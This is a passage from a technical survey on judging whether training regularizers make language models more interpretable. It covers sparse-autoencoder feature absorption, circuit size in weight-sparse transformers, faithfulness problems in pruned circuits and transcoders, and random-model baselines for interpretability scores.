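Suppose that two members are active and α is 0.5, so the threshold is 0.5. An SAE with λ = 0.3 does better with separate latents. If a regularizer halves all the activations, α falls to 0.25 and the threshold to 0.125, so the same SAE does better with one latent for the family, even though the structure of the model's features hasn't changed. Rescaling the activations removes this effect, but not the effect of a regularizer that shrinks only the parts that distinguish family members. Shrinking only those parts would be a real change in the model, though not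 necessarily a helpful one.

Absorption can also improve while the SAE gets worse. Gupte and colleagues set half of each model's weights to zero and tested the SAEs that other researchers had trained on the original models. These are their results for Gemma-2-9B when they removed the smallest weights:

| Measure | Original | Pruned |
|---|---|---|
| Fractional absorption (lower is better) | 0.100 | 0.092 |
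| Full absorption (lower is better) | 0.065 | 0.062 |
| Explained variance | 0.888 | 0.851 |
| Removing a spurious correlation | 0.324 | 0.231 |
| Removing one concept selectively | 0.060 | 0.030 |

Both absorption scores improved slightly, while the other three scores got worse. The SAEs were not newly trained, so the worse scores may partly reflect a mismatch between them and the pruned model. On Gemma-2-2B, the same pruning lowered fractional absorption from 0.084 to 0.080 but raised full absorption from 0.075 to 0.078.

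Two models' absorption rates can differ just because they are measured on different words, since the test counts only words that the probe classifies correctly. Suppose a baseline model's probe recognizes 100 words that start with S, and 20 of them are absorbed, for a rate of 20%. The regularized model no longer represents the spelling of 20 rarer words, including 12 of the absorbed ones, so its rate is 8/80, or 10%. But the baseline's rate on the 80 words that both probes recognize is also 10%, so the apparent halving of absorption comes only from the lost spelling information.

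A fair comparison therefore uses only the words that both probes classify correctly, and reports how many words each probe misclassified. As in any comparison of two models, the SAEs must be fresh and matched, and both the SAEs and the models need repeated training runs. Since L0 affects the absorption rate so much, the researcher should plot absorption against L0 for each model instead of reporting a single rate.

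A comparison should report the number of main latents alongside the absorption rate, because if an SAE splits a letter into more latents and the test accepts them all as main latents, fewer words will count as absorbed. Some letters may have no good latent. *Tree SAE* (2026) counts a latent as representing a letter only if its F1 is above 0.4. A comparison could apply the same rule to both models and report how many letters pass.

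### The limits of spelling

The first-letter test covers only 26 general features, all about the form of words, not their meaning. A regularizer could change how a model organizes concepts such as animals, emotions or programming errors without affecting any of these 26 features. Spelling is also an unusual hierarchy, since each word has exactly one first letter and a latent for a single word can always absorb that letter's feature.

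The absorption test also requires a model that has learned how words are spelled. Gupte and colleagues left Pythia-70M out of their absorption results because it had too few detectable first-letter features, and they note that, according to SAEBench, the test is reliable only for models with at least 2 billion parameters. Karvonen and colleagues found substantially different patterns on Pythia-160M than on Gemma-2-2B, which they attribute to the smaller model having learned the tested concepts less well. This seriously limits the test's use in research on regularizers, where many experiments train small models from scratch. The test is meaningless for the small Shakespeare model trained with SAE losses, because each of its tokens is a single character.

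Families of concepts are a possible replacement. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* extended the absorption test to them on GPT-2. Zhang and colleagues used families of nouns from WordNet, a database that records which things are kinds of other things. They measured how similar the SAE's directions were to the family's general direction and to those of its members. On Pythia-160M, the difference between these two similarities followed the order their theory predicted, with correlations of −0.61 at layer 6 and −0.91 at layer 11 on families they had not used to develop the measure. Groups of unrelated words did not reproduce the result.

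That measure concerns the directions in the dictionary, so it cannot replace a test of when latents fire. But such a test could use words from the same families. For models trained on children's stories, a researcher might use animals, food and family members, after checking with probes that both models represent each general category and its members.

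## Circuit size

Scores for individual latents and neurons don't measure how many of them a model uses for a task, or how they work together. Researchers study this by extracting a *circuit*, a subset of the model's parts and connections that can carry out the task by itself. If a regularizer lets a model do the same tasks with smaller circuits, a person has less to trace. Circuit size is a simple count, but it depends heavily on how researchers search for the circuit and what they do with the rest of the model.

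### Extracting a circuit

A circuit consists of *nodes* joined by *edges*. A node is a unit of computation, such as a neuron, an attention head or an SAE latent, and an edge is a connection through which one node affects another. To test a candidate circuit, a researcher *ablates* every node outside it, fixing each node's activation so that it no longer depends on the input. Zero ablation, used in the loss-recovered score, sets the activation to zero, and *mean ablation* sets it to the node's average over some body of text.

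Suppose a neuron outputs about 5 on every input, and later layers have adapted to this. Zero ablation replaces the 5 with 0, which may disrupt the model, in which case the neuron has to stay in the circuit. Mean ablation keeps the output at about 5, so the circuit can leave the neuron out.

Two ratios describe how well a circuit does:

sufficiency = (m_circuit − m_none) / (m_full − m_none)

remainder = (m_rest − m_none) / (m_full − m_none)

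Here m measures performance, for example by how much the model's score for the right answer exceeds its score for a wrong one. The four values are for the full model, the circuit alone, the model with only the circuit ablated (m_rest), and the model with every node ablated (m_none). If these are 5, 4.6, 1.4 and 1, sufficiency is 0.9 and the remainder is 0.1. A perfect circuit would have a sufficiency of 1 and a remainder of 0. Arora and colleagues call these two ratios faithfulness and completeness. A circuit can score well on both without working the way the full model does.

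Barez and colleagues note that a circuit is rarely small, sufficient and necessary at once. In the TopK-constrained model that Korznikov and colleagues trained on children's stories, 20 neurons could reproduce at least 95% of the target word's probability on 14 of 16 prompts, but ablating the 20 neurons cut that probability at least fivefold on only 11. On some prompts, other neurons could also produce the word.

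Adding nodes usually improves a circuit's performance, so sizes can be compared only when the circuits perform equally well. Researchers therefore set a target loss and look for the smallest circuit that reaches it.

### Weight-sparse transformers

The best-known use of circuit size to support a regularizer comes from OpenAI. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2-style models on Python code while forcing most of their weights to be zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix. They gradually lowered the fraction they kept, usually over the first half of training, to about one in 1,000 in the sparsest models. They also limited nonzero activations to about a quarter of those at each node location. A neuron with few connections can't easily spread a concept over many parts of the model,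 which should make each part simpler.

They wrote 20 tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a piece of code. One task is to choose whether to close a string with a single or a double quote. Another is to tell whether a variable holds a set or a string, which determines what can follow its name. Each node is a single neuron, a single channel within an attention head, or a single entry that a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes.

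To find a circuit, they used *learned masks*. Each node gets a trainable number. If the number is positive, the node works normally, and otherwise mean ablation applies. The model's own weights stay fixed while training adjusts the masks to minimize

task loss + λ · (number of nodes kept)

Gradient descent can't train an on–off switch directly, so the method uses the slope of a smooth curve instead. A final search finds how many nodes are needed to reach a task loss of 0.15, or a typical probability of about 86% for the right answer. The settings were tuned separately for every model and task, with 256 pruning runs for each combination.

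Learned masks produced much smaller circuits than ranking nodes by their estimated effect did. The size of an extracted circuit is therefore only an upper limit on the size of the smallest circuit that would pass the test. If the search works worse on one of the two models being compared, that model will seem to need larger circuits.

The main score is the geometric mean, across tasks, of the number of edges in each task's circuit. For circuits of 10 and 1,000 edges it is 100, while the ordinary mean is 505. The geometric mean keeps a few huge circuits from dominating the score, but shrinking one circuit from 10 edges to 5 cancels out another's growth from 1,000 to 2,000.

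The sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of a dense model with similar pretraining loss, and the ratio was roughly the same at every target loss. To test whether a circuit was necessary for its task, Gao and colleagues ablated it and left the rest of the model intact, and performance on the task collapsed.

Matching pretraining loss was important, because training a sparse model on more text improved its predictions but generally made its circuits larger.

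Part of the reduction in edges follows from the sparsity constraint itself. Suppose a circuit has 10 channels feeding 20 neurons. A dense model has 200 edges between them, but if only one in ten of those weights is nonzero, the same nodes have 20 edges. As Leo Gao notes in *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, sparse weights imply sparse circuits if neurons and residual channels are treated as the features. A circuit with fewer edges is still easier to trace, but the lower count doesn't show that the model uses fewer parts, so a comparison should report nodes as well as edges.

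A weight-sparse model can also be much wider than a dense model with the same loss, which gives the circuit search more nodes to choose from. Fixing the total number of parameters, including zeros, removes this difference in width. In that comparison, sparser models still had smaller circuits but predicted text worse.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of similar ability, partly because graphics processors handle scattered zeros inefficiently. Gao and colleagues could not keep the models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they expect such models will never match the most capable ones. They have therefore begun training sparse models alongside dense ones and learning maps between their activations, so that the sparse model might help explain the dense one.

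### How one model closes a string

A Python string that opens with a double quote has to close with one. The circuit for predicting the closing quote has 12 nodes and 9 edges, and most of the computation happens in one attention head. An attention head lets a token collect information from earlier tokens. It compares the token's *query* with each earlier token's *key* to calculate a weight for that earlier token, then adds up the earlier tokens' *values* using those weights.

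1. In the first feed-forward layer, one neuron is positive on an opening quote of either kind. Another is positive on a double quote and negative on a single one.
2. A later attention head uses the first neuron as its key and the second as its value.
3. The last token's query is always positive, so the head attends to the opening quote and copies its value. A positive value leads the model to write a double quote, and a negative value a single one.

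This is a complete algorithm that a person can follow, and Gao and colleagues checked parts of it separately. For example, fixing the query at a constant raised the model's loss on its training text by 0.000026 per token, compared with 0.000147 for setting it to zero.

The researchers chose the three circuits they interpreted by hand because they looked simple. Each took about a day, including removing unneeded nodes that the pruning had missed. The string-closing circuit's two neurons and two attention channels have 41 edges to the rest of the model, and the circuit uses 9 of them. In a circuit that counts nested brackets, which the researchers used to predict some of the model's mistakes, six channels have 283 edges to the rest of the model. A small circuit can therefore consist of parts that also do a lot of other work, which the circuit's edge count doesn't include.

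### Circuits that don't match the model

*Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) repeated the main comparison with one dense and three weight-sparse two-layer models trained on simple stories. The three tasks were to continue "when leo ran to the beach" with "he" or "she", to continue "when rita was at the house, alex hugged" with "him" or "her", and to end a sentence with a period or a question mark.

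The original result mostly held up. At a given loss, the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model on both pronoun tasks. On the punctuation task, only two of the three sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller. Drori measured circuit size by counting nodes, so the reduction can't come only from fewer edges between the same nodes. But the sparse models were also much wider, with 1,024 to 4,096 entries in each activation compared with 128 in the dense model. They also had different numbers of nonzero weights.

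Drori then tested whether the circuits reflected what the models were doing. The first test turned the pronoun task into a nonsense task, in which the correct next word was "when" after a female name and "is" after a male one. The model had no reason to learn this rule, but pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that followed it with over 95% accuracy. The real pronoun task needed only about 10 nodes for a similar loss. It is somewhat reassuring that the nonsense task needed more nodes, but 30 is still very few for a task that the model doesn't do.

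This is less surprising given that a search for 30 nodes out of 10,000 has more than 10^87 subsets to choose from. To compare two models, a researcher could run the same nonsense tasks on both. If the regularized model's circuits are smaller by the same factor on nonsense tasks as on real ones, the regularizer may only have made it easier to assemble circuits from the model's parts.

Another pronoun circuit uses a single attention head. In the full model, this head attends strongly from the last token to the name. The circuit kept none of the nodes that compute queries and keys, so its head attends equally to every token. It still works because the value nodes it kept fire strongly on names and hardly elsewhere, so even an equal average over all tokens carries the name's gender. A person reading this circuit would miss an important part of how the model finds the name.

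Some nodes also changed meaning. One was negative on female names in the pruned model but positive on male names in the original. Another distinguished questions from statements in the pruned model, but in the original its activation at the end of a sentence didn't predict which kind of sentence it was. Describing a node from its activations in the pruned model can therefore give a clear but wrong account of what it does in the original.

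The last test used prompts outside the pruning data. In the pruning data for the "him" or "her" task, the two people always had opposite genders. A circuit could succeed by matching the first person's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second person's. Only the first rule works when both people have the same gender. The widest model that Drori tested this way, with 3,072 entries in each activation, chose the right pronoun 89% of the time on opposite-gender prompts and 81% on same-gender ones, so it must have mostly used the first rule. Of 100 pruning runs with different random starting points, 77 reached the target loss of 0.15, and many of those circuits followed only the second rule.

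### How layer normalization lets a few nodes stand in for many

Part of the problem comes from *layer normalization*, which rescales a transformer's activations to a standard size. Pruning removes nodes that write to the residual stream, so the activations shrink, and normalization then scales up what is left.

In this invented example, 20 nodes each add 0.5 in the direction that favours the right answer, for a total of 10. The activation vector has length 50, so after normalization the signal is 10/50, or 0.2. Suppose the circuit keeps only two of the 20 nodes, and the vector's length falls to 5 because so many other nodes are gone. The signal is then 1/5, which is also 0.2, so two nodes seem to have the same effect as all 20.

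To prevent this, Drori recorded the number that normalization divided by in the full model and used the same number in the pruned one. In the example, the two nodes would then give a signal of only 1/50, or 0.02. With normalization frozen this way, circuits had to be much larger to reach a given loss. They handled same-gender prompts better in the model with 3,072 entries but worse in a smaller one with 1,024, so freezing the normalization did not make circuits reliably faithful. Drori tuned the pruning settings separately for each model, so luck in tuning could explain part of the difference.

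Gao and colleagues' method has a similar weakness. After pruning, they fit a scale and a shift to the circuit's output scores, though they weren't sure this was principled in general. A large enough scale could amplify a weak signal even with the normalization frozen.

### Whether the pruning or the training is at fault

Drori blames the pruning algorithm and thinks the results are little evidence about whether weight-sparse training is a good idea. That seems right, since sparse training could produce simpler computation that the pruning then misrepresents. But circuit size was the main quantitative evidence for the training method, so the 16-fold figure is now weaker support for it. Drori suggests finding a better measure of faithfulness, changing the pruning to satisfy it, and checking whether sparse models still have smaller circuits.

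One of Drori's measures was whether a circuit included the 20 nodes whose removal hurt task performance most. Every circuit examined did badly. However, many of the missing nodes had dense, hard-to-interpret activations, and Drori suspects that these nodes mainly keep the activations in their normal range. It isn't clear that a good circuit should have to include them.

A commenter on Drori's post also objected to its use of earlier work in which masking alone made vision networks with random weights perform well. The commenter compared this result to the *lottery ticket hypothesis*, the idea that large untrained networks contain small subnetworks that learn well by themselves. The commenter argued that finding a usable screw in a large pile of scrap metal doesn't prove that looking at a screw reveals nothing about its purpose. The reply was that lottery-ticket subnetworks are trained after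 being selected, while the networks in the cited work kept their random weights, and the commenter conceded this difference. The screw argument is still partly right, because finding a circuit in a random network doesn't show that the circuits in trained networks are accidents, though it does mean that low task loss can't show which ones are.

The most practical suggestion came from another commenter, who works on decomposing models' weights. When pruning removes thousands of nodes at once, it can delete a combination of effects that leaves the rest adding up to the right answer. Suppose node A adds 2 to the score for a nonsense answer, and nodes B and C each subtract 3. The full model gives that answer a score of −4, but a circuit that keeps only A gives it +2.

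The commenter proposed testing the circuit against an adversary that uses gradient ascent to choose which nodes outside the circuit to ablate, making the loss as high as possible. Here it could leave B on, which lowers the score to −1, so the circuit fails. The adversary has to make the same choice for a whole batch of inputs, because otherwise it could break even a faithful circuit by exploiting noise in individual inputs. According to the commenter, this test also makes it unnecessary to freeze the normalization.

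The adversary can also ablate nothing, which leaves the original model. A circuit for a nonsense task can't pass, since the original model fails the task. But a circuit that follows the wrong pronoun rule might pass, because both it and the original model do well on opposite-gender prompts. Catching that error requires prompts on which the two rules give different answers.

Gao and colleagues acknowledge that mean ablation is a fairly weak test. In *activation patching*, a node outside the circuit takes its value from a paired prompt with a different answer. This test was easier to pass than mean ablation, but the resulting circuits left out important steps. In the set-or-string task, both prompts in a pair use the same variable name, so activation patching can't detect the part of the circuit that copies the name. In a stricter test, based on causal scrubbing, each node outside the circuit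 takes a value from a random piece of training text. This test was much harder to pass than mean ablation.

Drori used zero ablation because it usually gave smaller circuits than mean ablation, though one reply to the post reported that other experiments generally showed the opposite. Drori later thought mean ablation might have been more faithful, even though it needed about 100 nodes for simple pronoun matching. Changing the ablation method can therefore affect circuit size about as much as the regularizer does. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites earlier evidence that circuit scores are very sensitive to such details. Both models in a comparison need the same ablation method, and the comparison is worth repeating with another method.

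### What counts as one unit

Dense models can have small circuits too, if researchers choose the right units. Arora and colleagues extracted circuits for subject-verb agreement, as in "the parents are", from the dense model Llama 3.1 8B. A feed-forward block computes its neurons' activations and then multiplies them by a matrix to produce its output. Circuits made of neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of entries in the output. The model and tasks were the same, so this difference comes entirely from the choice of unit. It is larger than the 16-fold difference between the sparse and dense models.

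With a better method for estimating each neuron's effect, a circuit of about 200 neurons had nearly perfect sufficiency and a remainder near zero, which is about as good as circuits of SAE latents. The SAE circuits could also include the SAE's reconstruction error as a node, so one node might contain everything the SAE had failed to explain.

The figure of 200 isn't directly comparable with the counts for weight-sparse models. Arora and colleagues counted a neuron separately at each token position, while Gao and colleagues counted it once for all positions. The 200 nodes also leave out attention. A circuit with few nodes can still have many edges. When Arora and colleagues pruned connections between neurons, they needed about 100,000 edges for a sufficiency of just over 80%. According to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, studies usually use an easier test, in which they keep all the outgoing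 connections of the selected parts instead of only those listed in the circuit. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) found that the circuits of pruned vision transformers had more nodes but fewer weights, so node and edge counts can move in opposite directions.

The choice of unit also affects how strong the dense baseline should be. In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) approximated each weight matrix W in a trained model by a product AB, where A and B are mostly zeros. Each column of A and the matching row of B form a unit with few connections. They replaced all 48 attention and feed-forward matrices in GPT-2 Small this way, then fine-tuned the nonzero values.

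The factored model had a loss of 3.44, compared with 3.45 for a model trained with sparse weights from the start. Both had 26.8 million nonzero weights. On two tasks, the two models needed similar numbers of edges. On two others, ablating the sparse-trained model's circuits barely hurt its performance or improved it, while the factored model's circuits passed the necessity test on all four tasks.

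Yan and colleagues also split one GPT-2 matrix into dense factors that reproduced it exactly. Circuits built from these factors needed more edges than circuits built from sparse factors, so factoring alone doesn't explain the small circuits. Their study doesn't fully test OpenAI's approach, because the sparse-trained model kept about 32% of its weights and had no limit on its activations. But it shows that a dense model's own neurons may be too weak a baseline, so a researcher should look for better units in the trained dense model before crediting a regularizer with smaller circuits.

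Circuit size can be repeatable even when the circuits themselves are not. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained dense and weight-sparse transformers to predict the next step in short logical proofs. They compared the share of nodes the circuits used under three training conditions. The conditions ranked in the same order when they repeated the extraction, and when they counted an attention head's queries and keys separately instead of together.

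Repeated extractions from the same model scored 0.78–0.80 on one measure of overlap between connections, where 1 means identical sets. Random choices of the same size scored nearly as high, at 0.75–0.77, in the models with 75% of their weights at zero. The rankings of the connections, however, agreed more than chance would predict. For one kind of circuit, the order of the training conditions changed when Sheng and Fu raised the permitted loss from 0.04 to 0.08. If conditions are compared at a single target loss, a slightly different target could therefore change which one ranks first.

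### Shorter circuits from transcoders

Researchers trace some circuits through a replacement model, which imitates the original but has transcoders in place of its feed-forward blocks. A *transcoder* resembles an SAE, but it predicts a feed-forward block's output from the block's input instead of rebuilding a single activation. Each latent in a *cross-layer transcoder* reads from one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and every later one. This keeps the circuits small, because one latent can represent a feature that several layers build up together.

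A cross-layer transcoder can also remove real steps. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) demonstrates this with a hand-built network that takes four binary inputs, a, b, c and d, and checks whether a differs from b and c differs from d. Four neurons in the first layer detect the differences, and one neuron in the second layer checks that both pairs differ. A cross-layer transcoder trained on all 16 possible inputs reproduced both layers' outputs perfectly, but none of its second-layer latents ever fired. Eight first-layer latents acted as a lookup table and wrote the final answer directly, so the transcoder's circuit has one step instead of the network's two.

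The sparsity penalty encourages a single latent to write to several layers. Once a latent is active, writing to another layer adds little or nothing to the penalty, while activating a second latent adds a full penalty. Some designs also penalize the length of everything a latent writes, taken as one long vector. If a latent writes a vector of length 1 to each of two layers, the combined length is √2, or about 1.41, which is still less than the penalty of 2 for two separate latents.

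Language models show signs of the same effect. In a cross-layer transcoder for GPT-2 Small, the first layer often had more than three times as many active latents as later layers, while ordinary transcoders had similar numbers at every layer. In circuits from a cross-layer transcoder for Gemma-2-2B, nearly all of the contribution to the predicted word came from the first two layers. With ordinary transcoders, the contribution was spread fairly evenly across the model. This evidence is indirect, because nobody knows the true circuits in these models.

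In a comment on the work, Drori asked for inputs on which the replacement and the original give different answers, because Drori thinks unfaithfulness matters only when it leads to wrong predictions about new inputs. The reply was that two methods of multiplication can agree on every input and still use different steps. Which view is right depends on the purpose. A lookup table may be good enough for predicting answers, but you can't use it to tell whether a model worked through intermediate steps or memorized the answer.

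A regularizer could shrink these circuits just by making a two-step computation easier to approximate in one step, even if the model still takes both steps. To check for this, a researcher can also extract circuits from both models with ordinary transcoders, then ablate the intermediate features in the original models. If a model's answer changes, it was using a step that the shorter circuit left out.

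## Random baselines for models and for dictionaries

Pruning can find a small circuit for a nonsense task that the model doesn't do, so a small circuit is weak evidence by itself. Researchers can check other scores in a similar way by applying the whole method to a *null model*, a comparison case with nothing learned to find. If the null model scores as high as the trained one, the score alone can't show that the method found something the trained model learned.

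*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in the salmon's brain that seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs, because it had not corrected for testing so many places at once. The paper argues that the harder cases in AI are effects large compared with chance but not with those found in a random network.

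A baseline for an SAE can use either a random model or a random dictionary. The random model tests whether training the model affected the score, and the random dictionary tests whether training the SAE did.

### SAEs on transformers with random weights

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared the trained models with these alternatives:

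- **Initial weights:** the saved version of each model from before any training.
- **Re-randomized weights:** random numbers with the same mean and variance as each trained weight matrix. One version also randomized the embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the model's input, and another kept the trained ones.
- **Noise control:** the trained model, but with fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding, so that a word had a different vector every time it appeared.

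The SAEs were TopK SAEs with 32 active latents and 64 times as many latents as the activation vector has entries. For each SAE, Llama 3.1 70B described 100 random latents and then judged the descriptions by fuzzing, which means using each description to decide whether marked tokens activate the latent. The score was the probability that the judge ranks a correctly marked example above an incorrectly marked one, so guessing gives 0.5.

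In Pythia-6.9B, the scores for the trained and random models overlapped, while the noise control stayed near 0.5. The random models did relatively badly at the smallest sizes, such as 70 million parameters, but the gap between trained and random models narrowed as size increased. The scores remained similar with ten times as much SAE training data on two of the models, and with a range of dictionary widths on a third.

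The reconstruction scores of trained and random models were also closer to each other than to those of the noise control. Re-randomized models resembled the trained ones more than the models with initial weights did, perhaps because re-randomizing preserves the size of the trained weights.

The interpretability score also barely changed with a much smaller SAE. On Pythia-1B, Heap and colleagues tested an SAE with four active latents and only twice as many latents as entries in the activation vector. It explained clearly less variance than the standard SAE, but its latents scored about as well. The score can still detect some failures, because it fell sharply in later layers when they trained the SAE on only a million tokens.

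Loss recovered isn't useful in this comparison. A random model predicts badly whether it runs on its original activations, the SAE's reconstructions or zeros, so the score divides one tiny difference by another. If the three losses are 10.90, 10.88 and 10.85, loss recovered is (10.88 − 10.85) / (10.90 − 10.85), or 60%, even though the model has no useful predictions to recover and does slightly better with its activations set to zero.

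### Token entropy

Many of the random models' latents simply detected a word. At layer 24 of one random Pythia-6.9B, the strongest examples for one latent were all the word "tasks". To measure this, Heap and colleagues calculated the entropy of each latent's activity over tokens, much as Takahashi and colleagues did for neurons, using the passages that activated the latent most:

entropy = −Σ pₜ ln pₜ

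where pₜ is the share of the latent's total activation that falls on token t. Low entropy means that the latent fires on few distinct tokens.

Average entropy rose with depth in the trained models. In the random models it tended to be lower and did not rise in the same way. But high entropy isn't a good sign by itself, because the noise control, whose latents fired on unrelated tokens, had consistently high entropy too. Unlike the random models, the trained Pythia-6.9B had some latents with both high entropy and high fuzzing scores, meaning that they fired on a variety of tokens and a description could still predict when. In the random models, latents that fired on more tokens generally had worse descriptions.

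This suggests comparing two trained models by the share of their latents that score high on both measures. But entropy is only a rough guide to how abstract a latent is. A latent that fires equally on "stop", "Stop", "STOP" and "stops" has an entropy of 1.4 but detects little more than one word.

### Why random networks produce latents that people can describe

Heap and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that text already has a sparse structure, and random layers preserve it. Suppose an input is x = Dz + ε, where z is a list of mostly inactive features, the columns of D are their directions, and ε is a little noise. Multiplying by a random weight matrix W gives

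Wx = (WD)z + Wε

This is still a sparse sum of the same features, but along new directions. Nonlinear layers don't preserve this structure exactly, but a small simulation suggested that they can preserve much of it.

The second explanation is that random layers create or strengthen sparse structure. One test compared inputs generated from 512 sparse features in 256 dimensions with Gaussian noise. SAEs could reconstruct the structured inputs much more sparsely than the noise. The difference was much smaller after both had passed through a random two-layer network, which suggests that the network's outputs were fairly sparse regardless of the input. Word vectors also became easier to reconstruct sparsely after passing through a random network.

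Heap and colleagues leave open which explanation matters more in transformers. The second explanation probably can't account for the fuzzing scores by itself, because there is no reason to expect a sparse direction created from noise to correspond to a word. Information about which token is present must also survive the random layers. This is easier in a transformer because layers only add to the residual stream.

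### Random dictionaries on a trained model

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* keeps the trained model and randomizes part of the SAE. The *frozen decoder* baseline fixes the latents' directions at random values and trains the encoder. The *frozen encoder* baseline fixes the encoder's weights, which largely determine when each latent fires, and trains the firing thresholds and the decoder. The *soft-frozen decoder* baseline lets each direction move during training but keeps its cosine similarity with its random starting point at 0.8 or more.

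The main results come from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with 73,728 latents and an L0 of 160. The best baseline scored 0.87 on automated interpretability, compared with 0.90 for a fully trained SAE. On sparse probing, which tests how well one latent identifies a concept, the scores were 0.69 and 0.72. On causal editing, which tests whether changing latents can alter one fact without altering related ones, the scores were 0.73 and 0.72.

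These figures use whichever baseline did best on each test, and no single baseline matched the trained SAE on everything:

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than its name suggests, because a direction that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its starting direction can still reach 0.6 with a feature at right angles to that start. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so training can align a direction with a feature much more closely than chance would. The paper calculates that the chance of any starting direction having a cosine of 0.8 with a given feature is below 10⁻³¹⁵, but this doesn't account for how far training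 can move the directions. Raising the minimum cosine from 0.8 to 0.95 lowered the probing score only from 0.66 to 0.64 and the editing score from 0.73 to 0.68, but even then a direction could reach a cosine of 0.31 with a feature.

For interpretability, the frozen encoder is the most relevant baseline because the score depends on when a latent fires. The encoder determines this, and both decoder baselines train it. With a frozen encoder, only about 30% of the latents scored above 0.7. The decoder baseline's score of 0.87 therefore shows that a latent can have a good description even if its decoder direction is mostly random, but not that random firing patterns are as easy to describe as learned ones.

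The probing results are less reassuring, because the frozen encoder achieved over 60% of the trained SAE's improvement over guessing, which would score 0.50. The paper attributes such scores to the size of the dictionary, because some of its tens of thousands of latents will match a concept by luck.

The differences between trained and random dictionaries are often small, but they are not always due to noise. Across two models, three layers and several kinds of baseline, fully trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 of 30 on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. At layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B, every SAE scored between 0.49 and 0.51 on editing, so the test could hardly have distinguished them.

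### Measures that separate trained models from random ones

In an earlier experiment on a one-layer transformer, researchers made a random model by shuffling the entries of each weight matrix. People found the trained model's latents more interpretable and could make little sense of the random model's, except for those tied to single tokens. The median automated score was higher for the random model because it had more single-token latents. Heap and colleagues cite the experiment as a case where automated scores also distinguished the two models, but the trained model's latents scored higher only among those not tied to single tokens.

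That experiment also tested whether a latent's description could predict which next tokens the latent made more likely. Median accuracy was 0.74 for the trained model and 0.50, or chance, for the random one. An SAE trains only on activations at its own layer, not on how the rest of the model uses them, so this result is better evidence that the latents reflect something the model learned.

Board games offer a test with known answers. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright et al., 2024) used models trained on lists of chess or Othello moves, which don't show the board directly. *Coverage* is calculated by finding the latent that best identifies each fact about the board, such as a knight on f3, and averaging the F1 scores of these latents. *Board reconstruction* measures how well latents that are at least 95% precise can together recover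 the whole position.

| Measure | Random model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Chess, coverage | 0.11 | 0.48 |
| Chess, board reconstruction | 0.01 | 0.85 |
| Othello, coverage | 0.27 | 0.52 |
| Othello, board reconstruction | 0.08 | 0.95 |

Heap and colleagues suggest that board games differ from language because useful concepts in games need not be rare. The measures probably matter at least as much, because a latent can get an excellent fuzzing score by detecting only the word "tasks", but detecting only the latest move isn't enough to determine where all the pieces are.

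A third approach measures the computation between two sets of latents. Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, trained one TopK SAE on the input of a feed-forward block and another on its output. The *Jacobian* is the table of slopes

Jᵢⱼ = ∂(output latent i) / ∂(input latent j)

With k active latents on each side, at most k² entries of J are nonzero for a given token. The training loss is the two reconstruction errors plus (λ/k²) Σ|Jᵢⱼ|, which encourages each output latent to depend on few input latents. The slopes are local, but they were also informative about larger changes. When the researchers lowered an input latent by 1, the slope predicted the size of the output's change almost exactly in 97.7% of cases.

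On Pythia-410M, far fewer Jacobian entries exceeded a given threshold in the trained model than in a re-randomized one. The penalty also made a bigger difference on the trained model. Ordinary SAEs showed a relatively small gap in the same direction. Farnik and colleagues call the finding preliminary. It covers single feed-forward blocks in Pythia models, and their group shares members with Heap's, so a replication by others would be useful.

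Like raw reconstruction error, Jacobian sparsity depends on the scale of the activations. If a regularizer halves a block's outputs, and the output SAE's latents halve with them, more Jacobian entries fall below a fixed threshold. Comparing two trained models therefore requires normalized activations.

### Testing a regularizer against both nulls

A regularizer might raise a score on its random version as well as on the trained model. To check, a researcher can compute the gain above the null for each model separately. These numbers are invented:

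| Interpretability score | Baseline | Regularized |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh SAE on the trained model | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| Fresh SAE on the model with random weights | 0.74 | 0.84 |
| Frozen-encoder SAE on the trained model | 0.62 | 0.71 |
| Gain above random weights | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Gain above a random encoder | 0.18 | 0.17 |

The regularizer raised the score by 0.08, but both null scores rose by at least as much. The result is therefore weak evidence that the regularized model learned features that are easier to describe. The smaller gains over the null scores don't show that the regularizer did harm either, because scores can't exceed 1 and the regularized model's higher null scores left less room for improvement. The raw scores belong in the report alongside the gains.

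The right random model depends on the regularizer. A penalty changes only the training, so the regularized and unregularized models can start from identical weights. Subtracting the score of that shared random model from both would leave the comparison unchanged. Re-randomizing each model's weights is more useful in this case because it preserves that model's weight sizes. If the regularizer is an activation function or a limit on active neurons, the random model must keep it. The Sparse Transformer's neurons scored 0.866 with only eight active per layer, and scoring a random version with the same limit would show how much of that score comes from the limit alone.

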